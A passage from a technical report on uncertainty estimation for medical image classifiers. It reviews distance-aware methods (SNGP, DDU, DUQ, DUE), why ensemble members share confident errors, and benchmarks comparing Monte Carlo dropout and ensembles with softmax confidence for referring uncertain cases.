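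Some training methods encourage collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process. The training objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training cases. For two cases with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², ignoring label noise. Moving their features closer together, so that k rises from 0.5 to 0.99, cuts the determinant from 0.75 to 0.02 and so lowers the penalty. In a two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line and put a point far from both classes in the same place as one of them.

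### The two-sided condition

The proposed remedy is to make the features preserve distances. Write h(x) for the features of an input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The network is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′).

The lower bound prevents collapse. The hazy eye is 6 units from the average healthy eye, so with L₁ = 0.5 their features must be at least 3 units apart. The upper bound keeps small changes in an image from causing large jumps in the features, which helps the network generalize. An upper bound alone would not prevent collapse, because a network that gave every image the same features would satisfy it.

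Residual connections are one way to obtain both bounds. A residual block adds its result to a copy of its input, so f(x) = x + g(x). If g shrinks every distance to at most L times its original size, with L below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖.

The copy carries the difference between the two inputs forward, and g can cancel only part of it. Spectral normalization limits L by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a difference.

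The guarantee weakens with depth because the bounds of successive blocks multiply. With L = 0.5, twelve blocks could shrink a difference to 1/4,096 of its original size. Earlier work also typically used looser limits, between 3 and 6, for which the lower bound no longer follows (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*).

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues uses a gradient penalty instead. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), learns a central point, or centroid, for each class. It gives an image a score K for each class, which is 1 if the image's features, after a class-specific transformation, coincide with the centroid and falls toward 0 as they move away. The highest score determines the prediction and also serves as the confidence score. Training adds the penalty

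λ(‖∇ₓ ΣK‖² − 1)²,

where ΣK is the sum of the class scores, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image and λ sets the strength. A gradient near zero means that the scores ignore small changes in the image, and a very large one means that they overreact. The penalty discourages both.

This does not strictly rule out collapse because, as van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge, the scores can still ignore any change at right angles to the gradient. DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, failed to produce a reasonable model. The paper attributes the failure to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalization instead. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*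 (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose bounds hold by construction.

### A distance-aware method: SNGP

Mardhani's SNGP head, described earlier, takes its name from the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, justify the design with a worst-case argument. Far from the training data, the relation between image and label could be anything, so the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. Suppose that a two-class model gives its predicted class probability p, and that the image has a probability w of belonging to the familiar domain. The best worst-case confidence is then

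wp + (1 − w)/2.

For the hazy eye, p is 0.989. If w were 0.2, confidence would fall to 60% and the eye would go to a specialist.

SNGP does not calculate w directly. It lowers confidence as an image's features move away from those of the training images:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization.
2. Convert its features into a long list of cosine values, Φ, using fixed random frequencies. The inner product of two such lists approximates the similarity exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 with distance.
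3. Learn output weights for Φ as in a Bayesian linear model.
4. Calculate the covariance matrix of these weights, (I + Σ p(1 − p)ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, where the sum runs over the training cases and p is the predicted probability for each.
5. For a new image, calculate the variance of the logits from this matrix and shrink the logits if the variance is high.

The matrix has the same form as the posterior covariance in linear regression, except that each training case is weighted by p(1 − p) instead of one over the noise variance. A case with a predicted probability of 50% therefore has a weight of 0.25, and one with 97% has a weight of about 0.03.

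With a finite list of cosine values, the variance shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, even where there are no training data. In a demonstration by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between training points was high when it was trained on 1,000 points, but with a million it was as low in the gap as near the data. Their alternative, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), replaces the cosine values with a small set of learned reference points in feature space, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high with both training set sizes.

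Early tests mostly measured whether these methods could recognize unfamiliar images. The usual measure is detection AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. With CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar images and house numbers as unfamiliar ones, DUE reached 0.958, SNGP 0.940, an ordinary network 0.932 and an ensemble of five networks 0.967. A method related to DUE scored 0.959 with the distance constraint and 0.498, no better than chance, without it. That comparison also changed the type of network, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

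DUE also did well in a referral test on data from a program for infant health and development, where the task was to predict the effect of treatment under added covariate shift. Referring a random half of the cases left a typical error of 1.63 in the rest, and referring the most uncertain half left 1.05. For an ensemble of five, the errors were 1.74 and 1.19.

### A density method: Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

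Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether such elaborate output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and adds a check on the features:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization in the usual way.
2. Pass the training images through it once more and calculate the mean and covariance of the features in each class.
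3. For a new image, add up the normal densities of the classes, weighted by how common each class is. A low total means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high, use softmax entropy to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

The density and the prediction come from separate models because the best description of where features lie is generally not the best-calibrated classifier.

DDU had a detection AUROC of 0.979 in the house-number test, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. The benefit depended on the type of network. On a harder test with unusual photographs, density raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.59 in a residual network, but only from 0.505 to 0.517 in VGG-16, which has no residual connections. DDU and DUQ remain in use, and the uncertainty software described in *probly* (2026) includes both.

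### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions are different targets

An uncertainty score can flag unfamiliar images without identifying the classifier's mistakes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using corrupted photographs and street scenes. They also built a simulated driving dataset, trained the networks on its midday scenes, and tested them on scenes with lower sun and increasing rain. For street scenes, the network classifies every pixel, so each pixel counts as a prediction. The table shows failure AUROC, calculated over clean and shifted images together.

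| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU was worse than softmax entropy in every test. In the driving simulation, its score was slightly worse than random, so referring the pixels with the lowest density would have tended to remove correct predictions before incorrect ones. SNGP beat softmax entropy on the corrupted images, but the two were practically equal in the simulation. Postels and colleagues nonetheless describe SNGP's advantage as consistent.

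Mukhoti and colleagues had used the same corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and found DDU better than SNGP and softmax entropy at telling corrupted images from clean ones. The two results are compatible because feature density responds to anything unusual in an image, including changes that do not affect the answer. Postels and colleagues argue that this extra information makes density a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Of the single-network methods they tested, only SNGP takes its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities.

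They also varied the strength of the distance constraint and found no clear link between a stronger constraint and better failure detection. They suspect the problem is the distance measure, because the sum of squared pixel differences is a poor guide to whether two images differ in a meaningful way. By this measure, shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it more than adding a small lesion.

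### What prevents collapse, and what it costs

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared networks without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. Most of the protection against collapse came from the residual connections. In a two-dimensional test, a network with a looser spectral normalization limit behaved much as it did with residual connections alone. Training a network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, still let one of the two dimensions collapse completely.

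Keeping more information also made networks trained on handwritten digits perform worse on colored versions. The constraint preserved color in the features, even though color does not indicate which digit an image shows. On CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, the constraint did not significantly improve the detection of unfamiliar images. Pretraining on a large photograph collection helped more, raising DUE's average detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.80 to 0.90.

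The mathematical guarantee also has a gap, because Smith and colleagues prove that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz. The network in DUE reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph to 640 features, so it must place some pairs of different images arbitrarily close together.

Much of the loss occurs when the network downsamples an image, for example by keeping every second pixel. The rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. Blurring first keeps these two rows distinct but still removes the fine pattern. This loss could matter for medical devices, because sensor noise and sharpening appear mainly in fine detail. An earlier layer can convert a fine texture into a coarser signal that survives downsampling, but the classifier's training rewards this only if the texture helps predict the label.

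Coarse differences between inputs are more likely to survive, and Smith and colleagues show that residual blocks preserve them under certain conditions. In one set of tests on small pictures of clothing, they found no violations when the spectral limit was below 1 and few when it was higher. Even without spectral normalization, the blocks met the test in 86% to 100% of the cases checked, which fits the finding that residual connections are mainly responsible for preserving these differences. A deliberate search could still find very different images with nearly the same features.

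### Reading an earlier layer

If information disappears on the way through a network, an earlier layer may still hold it. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use this idea to add an uncertainty score to a finished classifier without retraining it. They choose a layer by means of two measurements on labeled images:

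- the share of the variation in the features that lies within classes, which must be above 0.2;
- the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average, which should be as high as possible.

They compress that layer's output, fit a normal distribution to each class as in DDU, and use the density to recognize unfamiliar images. For VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, this raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.93 to 1.00. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%, while calibration error dropped from 0.023 to 0.005. These tests used small standard images and did not cover a change of medical device.

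The within-class measurement comes from research on neural collapse, the tendency of training images of the same class to bunch tightly around their class average late in training. Feature collapse is a different phenomenon, which concerns where unfamiliar images land. A network could bunch its training images tightly and still place an unfamiliar image far from every class.

Conversely, the selection rule could approve a layer that gives no warning about haze. In the retinal example, the network has dropped haze completely, yet the variation within classes is 1 out of a total of 3.25, or 31%, which passes the 0.2 test. The measurement uses only familiar images, so it cannot show what happens to unfamiliar ones.

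Feature collapse also differs from reliance on a shortcut. A network may represent both a chest drain and a collapsed lung in detail but give the drain too much weight. It then misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, even though its features represent the lung accurately. Preserving distances between inputs would not expose this error if such patients were common in training. The two faults can occur together, because training does less to make the network keep other information when the drain already predicts the label.

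### When every image from a new scanner looks unusual

Preventing collapse can cause too many referrals. Suppose the new camera takes 1,000 photographs, and the classifier grades 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly because of hidden lesions. If the network discards information about the haze, the feature-based scores give no reason to refer any of the 100 errors. If the network keeps it, every photograph lies about 6 units from the training images. A cutoff of 3 units then refers nearly all the errors, but also nearly all of the 900 correctly graded photographs.

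Ranking the new photographs by distance does little to identify likely mistakes, because the distance depends mostly on haze. Ordinary variation in haze spreads most of the distances between about 5 and 7, while a lesion reading midway between the two classes, where the classifier is least certain, raises the distance only from 6 to 6.2.

The worst-case rule behind SNGP has the same limitation. If every image from the new camera has a 0.2 probability of being familiar, no confidence score can exceed 60%, and a clinic that refers anyone scoring below 90% refers every patient imaged with that camera. If the clinic instead refers a fixed share of these patients, it refers the same ones as it would with softmax confidence, because the rule lowers the scores without changing their order.

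Some medical networks learn features that separate sites. Srivastava and colleagues found that pretraining made American and Indian retinal photographs easier to tell apart. DDU's poor result in the driving simulation may have a similar cause, since low sun makes a whole scene unusual, including the parts that the network still classifies correctly. This explanation is inferred from simulated scenes, and there is little direct evidence from real scanners.

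Recent biomedical tests suggest that distance-aware methods can also miss subtle changes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP trained on one image collection scored 0.85 to 0.96 on five clearly different collections, but only 0.45 on the one that most resembled the training images. Images from a new scanner in the same specialty would probably be closer to that last case. The paper still concludes that SNGP detects unfamiliar images substantially better than an ordinary network or Monte Carlo dropout.

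Mardhani's SNGP head failed on a new retinal collection. It sat on top of a frozen network, so it could not have recovered any differences that the network had already discarded. The study did not test whether feature collapse caused the failure. Mardhani cautions that this implementation's failure does not show that SNGP is ineffective in general.

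## Why separately trained models agree on the same wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble exposes an error only if the networks make different mistakes.

Suppose five classifiers each misgrade 10% of retinal photographs. If their errors were independent, all five would misgrade the same photograph only once in 100,000. Now suppose instead that 4% of photographs are misleading, and that each classifier misgrades 90% of these and a much smaller share of the rest, with independent errors within each group. Each classifier still misgrades 10% of all photographs, but all five are wrong together on 2.4% of them. If there are only two possible grades, all five give the same wrong grade to those photographs, so the classifiers show no disagreement.

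### What ensemble members share

The members of a standard deep ensemble share their training images, architecture and training procedure. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the images.

Any of the elements the models share can lead them to the same error. If small, bright, round lesions were almost always benign in the training data, every member of the ensemble learns to classify them as benign. If training favors an easy cue, every member may rely on it, as happened with the 32 networks that used only the handwritten digit.

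The architecture can have a similar effect. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by mixing information from neighboring points in each layer. Separately trained networks gave very similar predictions. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five raised the likelihood assigned to the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% on well-known image benchmarks. The gains were no larger under covariate shift. Vieira and colleagues link the similarity to the mixing step, which smooths out differences between neighboring points and so limits how much the networks' predictions can differ.

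Image networks trained from different random starting weights vary in their predictions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts with variants of a single trained network, made by dropout and three other ways of changing the trained weights. On a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the variants stayed close to the network they came from, while networks with different starts lay far apart.

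The difference was also large on photographs of house numbers. A measure of disagreement closely related to mutual information was 0.38 for separately started networks and between 0.03 and 0.16 for networks sampled from a single training run or from the weights around its solution. The researchers did not give a figure for dropout in this test.

This helps explain why Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles can give different warnings. Every dropout pass comes from the same trained network, so if that network learned to rely on a chest drain, most passes probably will too.

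Networks that learn different solutions can still make many of the same errors. If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made unrelated errors, they would give different labels to about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues calculated how often their own networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated, and found that even networks trained from different random starting points disagreed less often than that.

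They also found that the random starting weights contributed more variety than the order of the images. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a similar result for small networks that predict text one character at a time. Changing both the data order and the starting weights produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the starting weights alone.

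Networks disagree much less when they share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues partly trained one network, copied it, and trained the copies on the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted formula, copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent networks. The percentage may differ for medical images, but the finding is relevant because medical classifiers often start from the same pretrained network.

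### Disagreement on unfamiliar images

A common argument for ensembles is that their members agree on familiar images, where the training data constrain them, and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. Their split resembles the entropy decomposition but uses a simpler measure of uncertainty,

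U(p) = 1 − Σ p_c²,

which is zero when one class has all the probability. For M models with average prediction p̄,

U(p̄) = diversity + (1/M) Σ U(p_m),

where diversity is the variance of the models' probabilities, added up over the classes. For example, if three retinal models give "healthy" a probability of 0.97 and two give it 0.03, the total uncertainty is 0.48. The average single-model uncertainty is 0.06 and the diversity is 0.42.

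Abe and colleagues trained ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared each ensemble's predictions on ordinary test images with those on images from other collections and on artificially corrupted images. The ensembles were more diverse on the shifted images, as the common argument predicts.

Diversity among the networks rose on the shifted images only because more of those images were ones on which single networks were already uncertain. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images with the same average single-model uncertainty, diversity was almost identical, and in every comparison the difference was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, produces extra variance on unfamiliar data even after a similar adjustment.

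An ensemble's disagreement may therefore add little warning for referral if each network remains confident on images from a new camera. Suppose that predictions made with 97% confidence are wrong more often on the new camera's images than on the old one's. These results suggest that the networks would not disagree more often on the new images at that confidence, despite the extra errors.

The result concerns averages, however. Among images with the same single-model uncertainty, the ensemble's models disagree on some and agree on others. Abe and colleagues did not test whether the images with disagreement were misclassified more often, so disagreement could still help identify individual errors. They also used everyday photographs, not medical scans.

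They also compared an ensemble with one larger network, using the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. For each image, the ensemble's Brier score is its members' average score minus their diversity. Averaging their predictions therefore doesn't improve the score when all the members make the same confident error.

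An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newer collection with the same classes. Image by image, their improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the newer ones. Two equally accurate ensembles would be about as similar.

The ensemble thus helped mostly on images that a larger network also handled better. This weakens the idea that an ensemble corrects a kind of error that one good network cannot. But the correlation covers all images, including those that both classified correctly, so it does not show that the ensemble and the larger network were confidently wrong on the same images.

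### Skin lesions that mislead five methods

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, August 2026), a study of skin lesions, provides direct evidence of shared confident errors. It used 92,092 images from 18 sources in the ISIC Archive, a public collection. About 90% came from dermoscopy, in which a doctor photographs the skin through a magnifying instrument. The rest were ordinary close-ups and crops from whole-body photographs.

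The researchers compared five methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout;
- DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units;
- Flipout, which draws the weights from learned distributions;
- a deep ensemble of five networks;
- DUQ, which measures distance from a central point for each class.

All five used EfficientNet-B3, an image network, pretrained on everyday photographs. The main task was to decide whether a lesion was malignant, and the test set had about 5,920 images.

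The methods largely agreed on which images were uncertain. The correlation between two methods' rankings of the test images by entropy ranged from 0.54, for DropConnect and Flipout, to 0.91, for DUQ and the deep ensemble. Koole and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely a property of the image rather than the method.

They then sorted the images by difficulty. For each method they tested, they counted how many of the other four misclassified an image, which gave tiers from 0 to 4. They left out the method under test because its own errors would otherwise have helped define the difficulty used to judge it.

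Every method's average entropy rose with difficulty, then dipped in tier 4, where all four other methods were wrong. Overconfidence peaked in the same tier. Referring images by entropy would therefore catch many that the methods disagree on but miss some that nearly all of them get wrong.

Ambiguous images rarely cause all four methods to err together, which helps to explain the dip. If each method has an even chance of misclassifying an image and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong only one time in 16. Images that all four get wrong are therefore more likely to lie well on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where entropy is low. Incorrect labels could add to the pattern, since methods that classified a mislabeled image correctly would seem confidently wrong.

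Koole and colleagues noticed one possible cause of shared errors. Almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low entropy had a clinician's measurement marker beside them, and the networks may have learned to treat the marker as a sign that a lesion is harmless. This would be dangerous because clinicians measure lesions that concern them, so a malignant lesion with a marker could get a confident "non-malignant" from every method. The researchers did not count these cases or test the effect of removing the markers.

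A shared response to irrelevant details can also raise uncertainty. Images from one Australian hospital had a white background, while those from the other sources had a black one. All five methods had their highest average entropy and lowest accuracy on that hospital's images. When the researchers replaced the white background with black in 16 of them, average entropy fell for every method. This shared sensitivity would have helped referral, because the unusual images were also harder to classify.

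Referral was useful overall. The deep ensemble's error rate was 7.4% on all images and 2.5% on those left after referring the 20% with the highest entropy. In this test set, that corresponds to about 440 errors before referral and 120 silent errors after it, so referral caught nearly three quarters of the errors.

But the test images came from the same pool as the training images, so the study did not test referral on a new hospital or device. The methods also shared a network type, pretraining and training data, so the high correlations could instead reflect weaknesses they all inherited. Most of the test images were classified correctly, and the correlations cover all of them, so the correlations do not measure agreement on errors.

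The researchers kept a separate set of 3,289 lesions out of training. The sources of these lesions had labeled them indeterminate, so they provide a check that does not depend on the models. Every method gave them higher average entropy than the ordinary test images. This supports the view that entropy reflects real ambiguity, but it does not help with images that look clear but are misleading.

### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

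*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found that larger neural networks disagree less than smaller ones. They might be expected to disagree more, because a network with more weights can fit the same training data in more ways. In linear regression with a fixed prior, adding unrelated features does raise the average posterior variance.

Researchers trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the number of units and the number of training images. They averaged the mutual information over the test images and repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. On the digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where the researchers had expected it to be highest. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

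The hole affected the detection of unfamiliar images. For large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was below 0.5, so the models tended to disagree more about familiar photographs than about house numbers. The same happened for small networks trained on many images. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data, which is closer to how developers usually train a classifier.

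The amount of training data also affected how well mutual information identified errors. In an ensemble of ten larger ResNet-18 networks, misclassified images had clearly higher mutual information than correctly classified ones when the training set was large, but differed little from them when there were very few training images.

Fellaji and Pennerath did not identify the cause. Their follow-up with colleagues, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji et al., 2024), attributes it to the approximation of the Bayesian posterior. It proves that with an exact posterior, mutual information cannot rise on average as training data are added. Their ensembles sometimes violated this rule, so they must have been poor approximations. The proof covers only added data, and the researchers say the exact reason mutual information falls as networks get larger is still unknown.

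As a remedy, they also proposed a "conflictual" ensemble in which each member learns a slight preference for a different class, much as if its training data had one false example of that class for every 20 real ones. Mutual information rose with network size in at least 96% of comparisons for these ensembles, against 17% or fewer for ordinary ones. The table shows averages over all network and training set sizes, with failure AUROC based on mutual information.

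| Training data | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, conflictual | Failure AUROC, ordinary | Failure AUROC, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.079 | 0.427 | 0.826 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.102 | 0.507 | 0.748 | 0.741 |

The remedy multiplied the disagreement among the models but did not make it a better indicator of errors, and on house numbers it became a worse one. More disagreement helps referral only if it occurs on the images the models get wrong.

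Other attempts to force disagreement have also had mixed results. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles with penalties or rewards for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones, partly because the reward also pushed apart predictions that were confident and correct. The best ensembles consisted of strong networks that disagreed relatively little. These experiments measured prediction quality instead of referral and, unlike D-BAT, did not use unlabeled images from a new site.

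*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a different explanation for the shrinkage. A large network may itself behave like an ensemble if it averages over many internal parts. Networks like this would then disagree less with one another because each one's output is already an average. The average of 12 independent predictions, for example, has one twelfth of the variance of a single prediction, so the averages of large groups are close to one another even when the predictions within each group vary widely.

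Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured how much the groups' average predictions disagreed. This disagreement fell as the groups became larger, although the 24 networks stayed the same. Detection of house numbers also became slightly worse.

If this explanation is right, much of the uncertainty moves to another part of the calculation instead of disappearing. Suppose that, for one patient, 60% of a large set of retinal networks give "healthy" a probability of 0.97 and the other 40% give it 0.03. The averages of large random groups of these networks would all be near 0.59, so the mutual information between groups would be almost zero. Total entropy would remain close to its maximum, so a clinic that refers by total entropy or softmax confidence would still refer the patient.

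Tests on ordinary networks fit this account but do not prove it. Kirsch trained ensembles on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar images. Making the networks 128 times as wide cut the gap between clothing and digits in average mutual information from 0.19 to 0.10. But the scores ranked clothing above digits slightly more reliably, with detection AUROC rising from 0.824 to 0.848.

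Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, report a similar pattern in larger image networks, with 4 million to 41 million weights. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total entropy fell to about 20%, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes improved. The average entropy of the individual networks often detected those classes better than mutual information did.

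Part of the fall is a mathematical result of using a small ensemble, which makes some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty impossible. Suppose five models give one of two classes an average probability of 99%. They disagree most if four give it 100% and the fifth gives it 95%, and even then mutual information is only 29% of the total entropy. With ten models and the same average, the maximum is 42%. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where this limit applies. Christensen and colleagues found that adding members raised the epistemic share, but they do not regard the limit as the only cause of the fall.

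A clinic that replaces a small network with a large one and keeps the same mutual information threshold will probably refer fewer patients, whether or not the new network makes fewer errors. Referring a fixed share of patients avoids this problem, as long as the errors still rank near the top by mutual information.

Separately trained models do not stop disagreeing as networks and datasets grow. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that uncertainty changes predictably with the size of the network and the dataset, and that large datasets typically do not make epistemic uncertainty negligible. How well referral works depends on how fast disagreement falls compared with the errors that the models share.

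Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided the avoidable part of a language model's average loss into two parts and estimated each. The visible part reflects disagreement among the members of an ensemble, and averaging their predictions removes it. The invisible part remains in the ensemble's prediction and includes errors that all members share. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so disagreement accounted for a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models.

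The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much loss is unavoidable. The measurements also come from text prediction, where a typical error is assigning a poor probability to the next word. They give some reason to expect that larger models will share fewer errors in total, but an error that every member of an ensemble makes with high confidence remains invisible however many members there are.

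## Whether Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles detect failures better than softmax confidence

When every network in an ensemble makes the same confident error, the ensemble misses it, as a single network would. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles could still be worth their extra computation if they catch other errors that softmax confidence misses. Several research groups have tested this by comparing confidence scores on the same classification tasks.

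### The early case for Bayesian referral

In 2017, Leibig and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which retinal photographs to refer. They reported in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* that dropout captured uncertainty better than simpler alternatives, and that referring uncertain cases improved diagnosis on the rest. Overconfidence is a calibration error that does not by itself worsen the ranking of cases, although neural networks' tendency toward it made softmax confidence seem a weak alternative.

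Band, Rudner and colleagues extended this work to more Bayesian methods and tested models trained on American photographs on Indian ones. Referral worked less well on the Indian photographs, and dropout and an ensemble reduced this decline but did not prevent it.

The two studies covered one disease and a single yes-or-no question. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore set out to test more kinds of medical image and to include non-Bayesian confidence scores.

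### Tests on familiar kinds of image

The benchmark compared nine scores on six medical image datasets. The scores included softmax confidence, dropout, ensembles, the Laplace approximation, the distance-based method DUQ and the learned score ConfidNet. Each ensemble averaged three networks. Dropout used 10 random passes per image, and using more did not notably improve the results.

The table shows how well three of the systems classified the images before any referral. The figures are accuracies for the first four collections and diagnostic AUROCs for the last two.

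| Images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, 11 organs | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| Kidney cells, 8 types | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Breast ultrasound, 3 classes | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Retinal photographs, retinopathy | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

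The ensemble was the best of the three on every collection, though on breast ultrasound the difference was negligible. Dropout hardly changed performance.

Bernhardt and colleagues measured error detection by failure AUROC and by the share of errors a system accepts when its threshold lets through 80% of correct predictions. No score consistently beat softmax confidence across the collections on either measure. They got the same result with two other types of network, leaving out the three methods that required too much computation to retrain.

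All the collections had failure AUROCs above 0.75, which is much better than chance but still leaves many silent errors. If the scores of right and wrong predictions followed bell curves of equal width, then at a failure AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that accepts 80% of the correct predictions would also accept about 46% of the errors.

The benchmark mainly tested performance on familiar data. Only the colon tissue collection had training and test images from different clinical centers, so the results provide little evidence about performance on new scanners or populations.

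More recently, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from an ensemble on familiar data, in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They used 5,000 ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid gland, 3,574 of which showed malignant lumps. Their system suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist. They compared an ensemble of five networks with the average result of the five individually, using softmax confidence for both.

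The risk-coverage area was 3.10% for the ensemble and 3.24% for a single network. The difference is small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With thresholds that sent about a third of the images to a radiologist, the ensemble classified 0.14% of the malignant nodules as not needing a biopsy, compared with 0.26% for a single network (roughly five nodules and nine). The public data do not identify patients, so images of the same person may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

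### Tests on shifted images

Jaeger and colleagues focused much more on shifts. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and the Camelyon17 tissue images. The test images included corrupted photographs, new subtypes of familiar classes, tissue from a new hospital, and objects from classes absent from training. They used 50 passes for dropout, and tested both convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

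The table gives some of their results as areas under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, so lower is better. "Dropout" here means the highest class probability after averaging the predictions from the 50 passes.

| Test images | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
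| Tissue, new hospital | 14.3 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 |
| Wildlife, familiar cameras | 6.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With convolutional networks, dropout had the lower area on all six familiar test sets and on five of the six shifted sets that kept the same classes. The exception was tissue from a new hospital, which is the case closest to this report's subject. With the transformer, dropout was better on five of the six familiar sets and worse on all six shifted sets.

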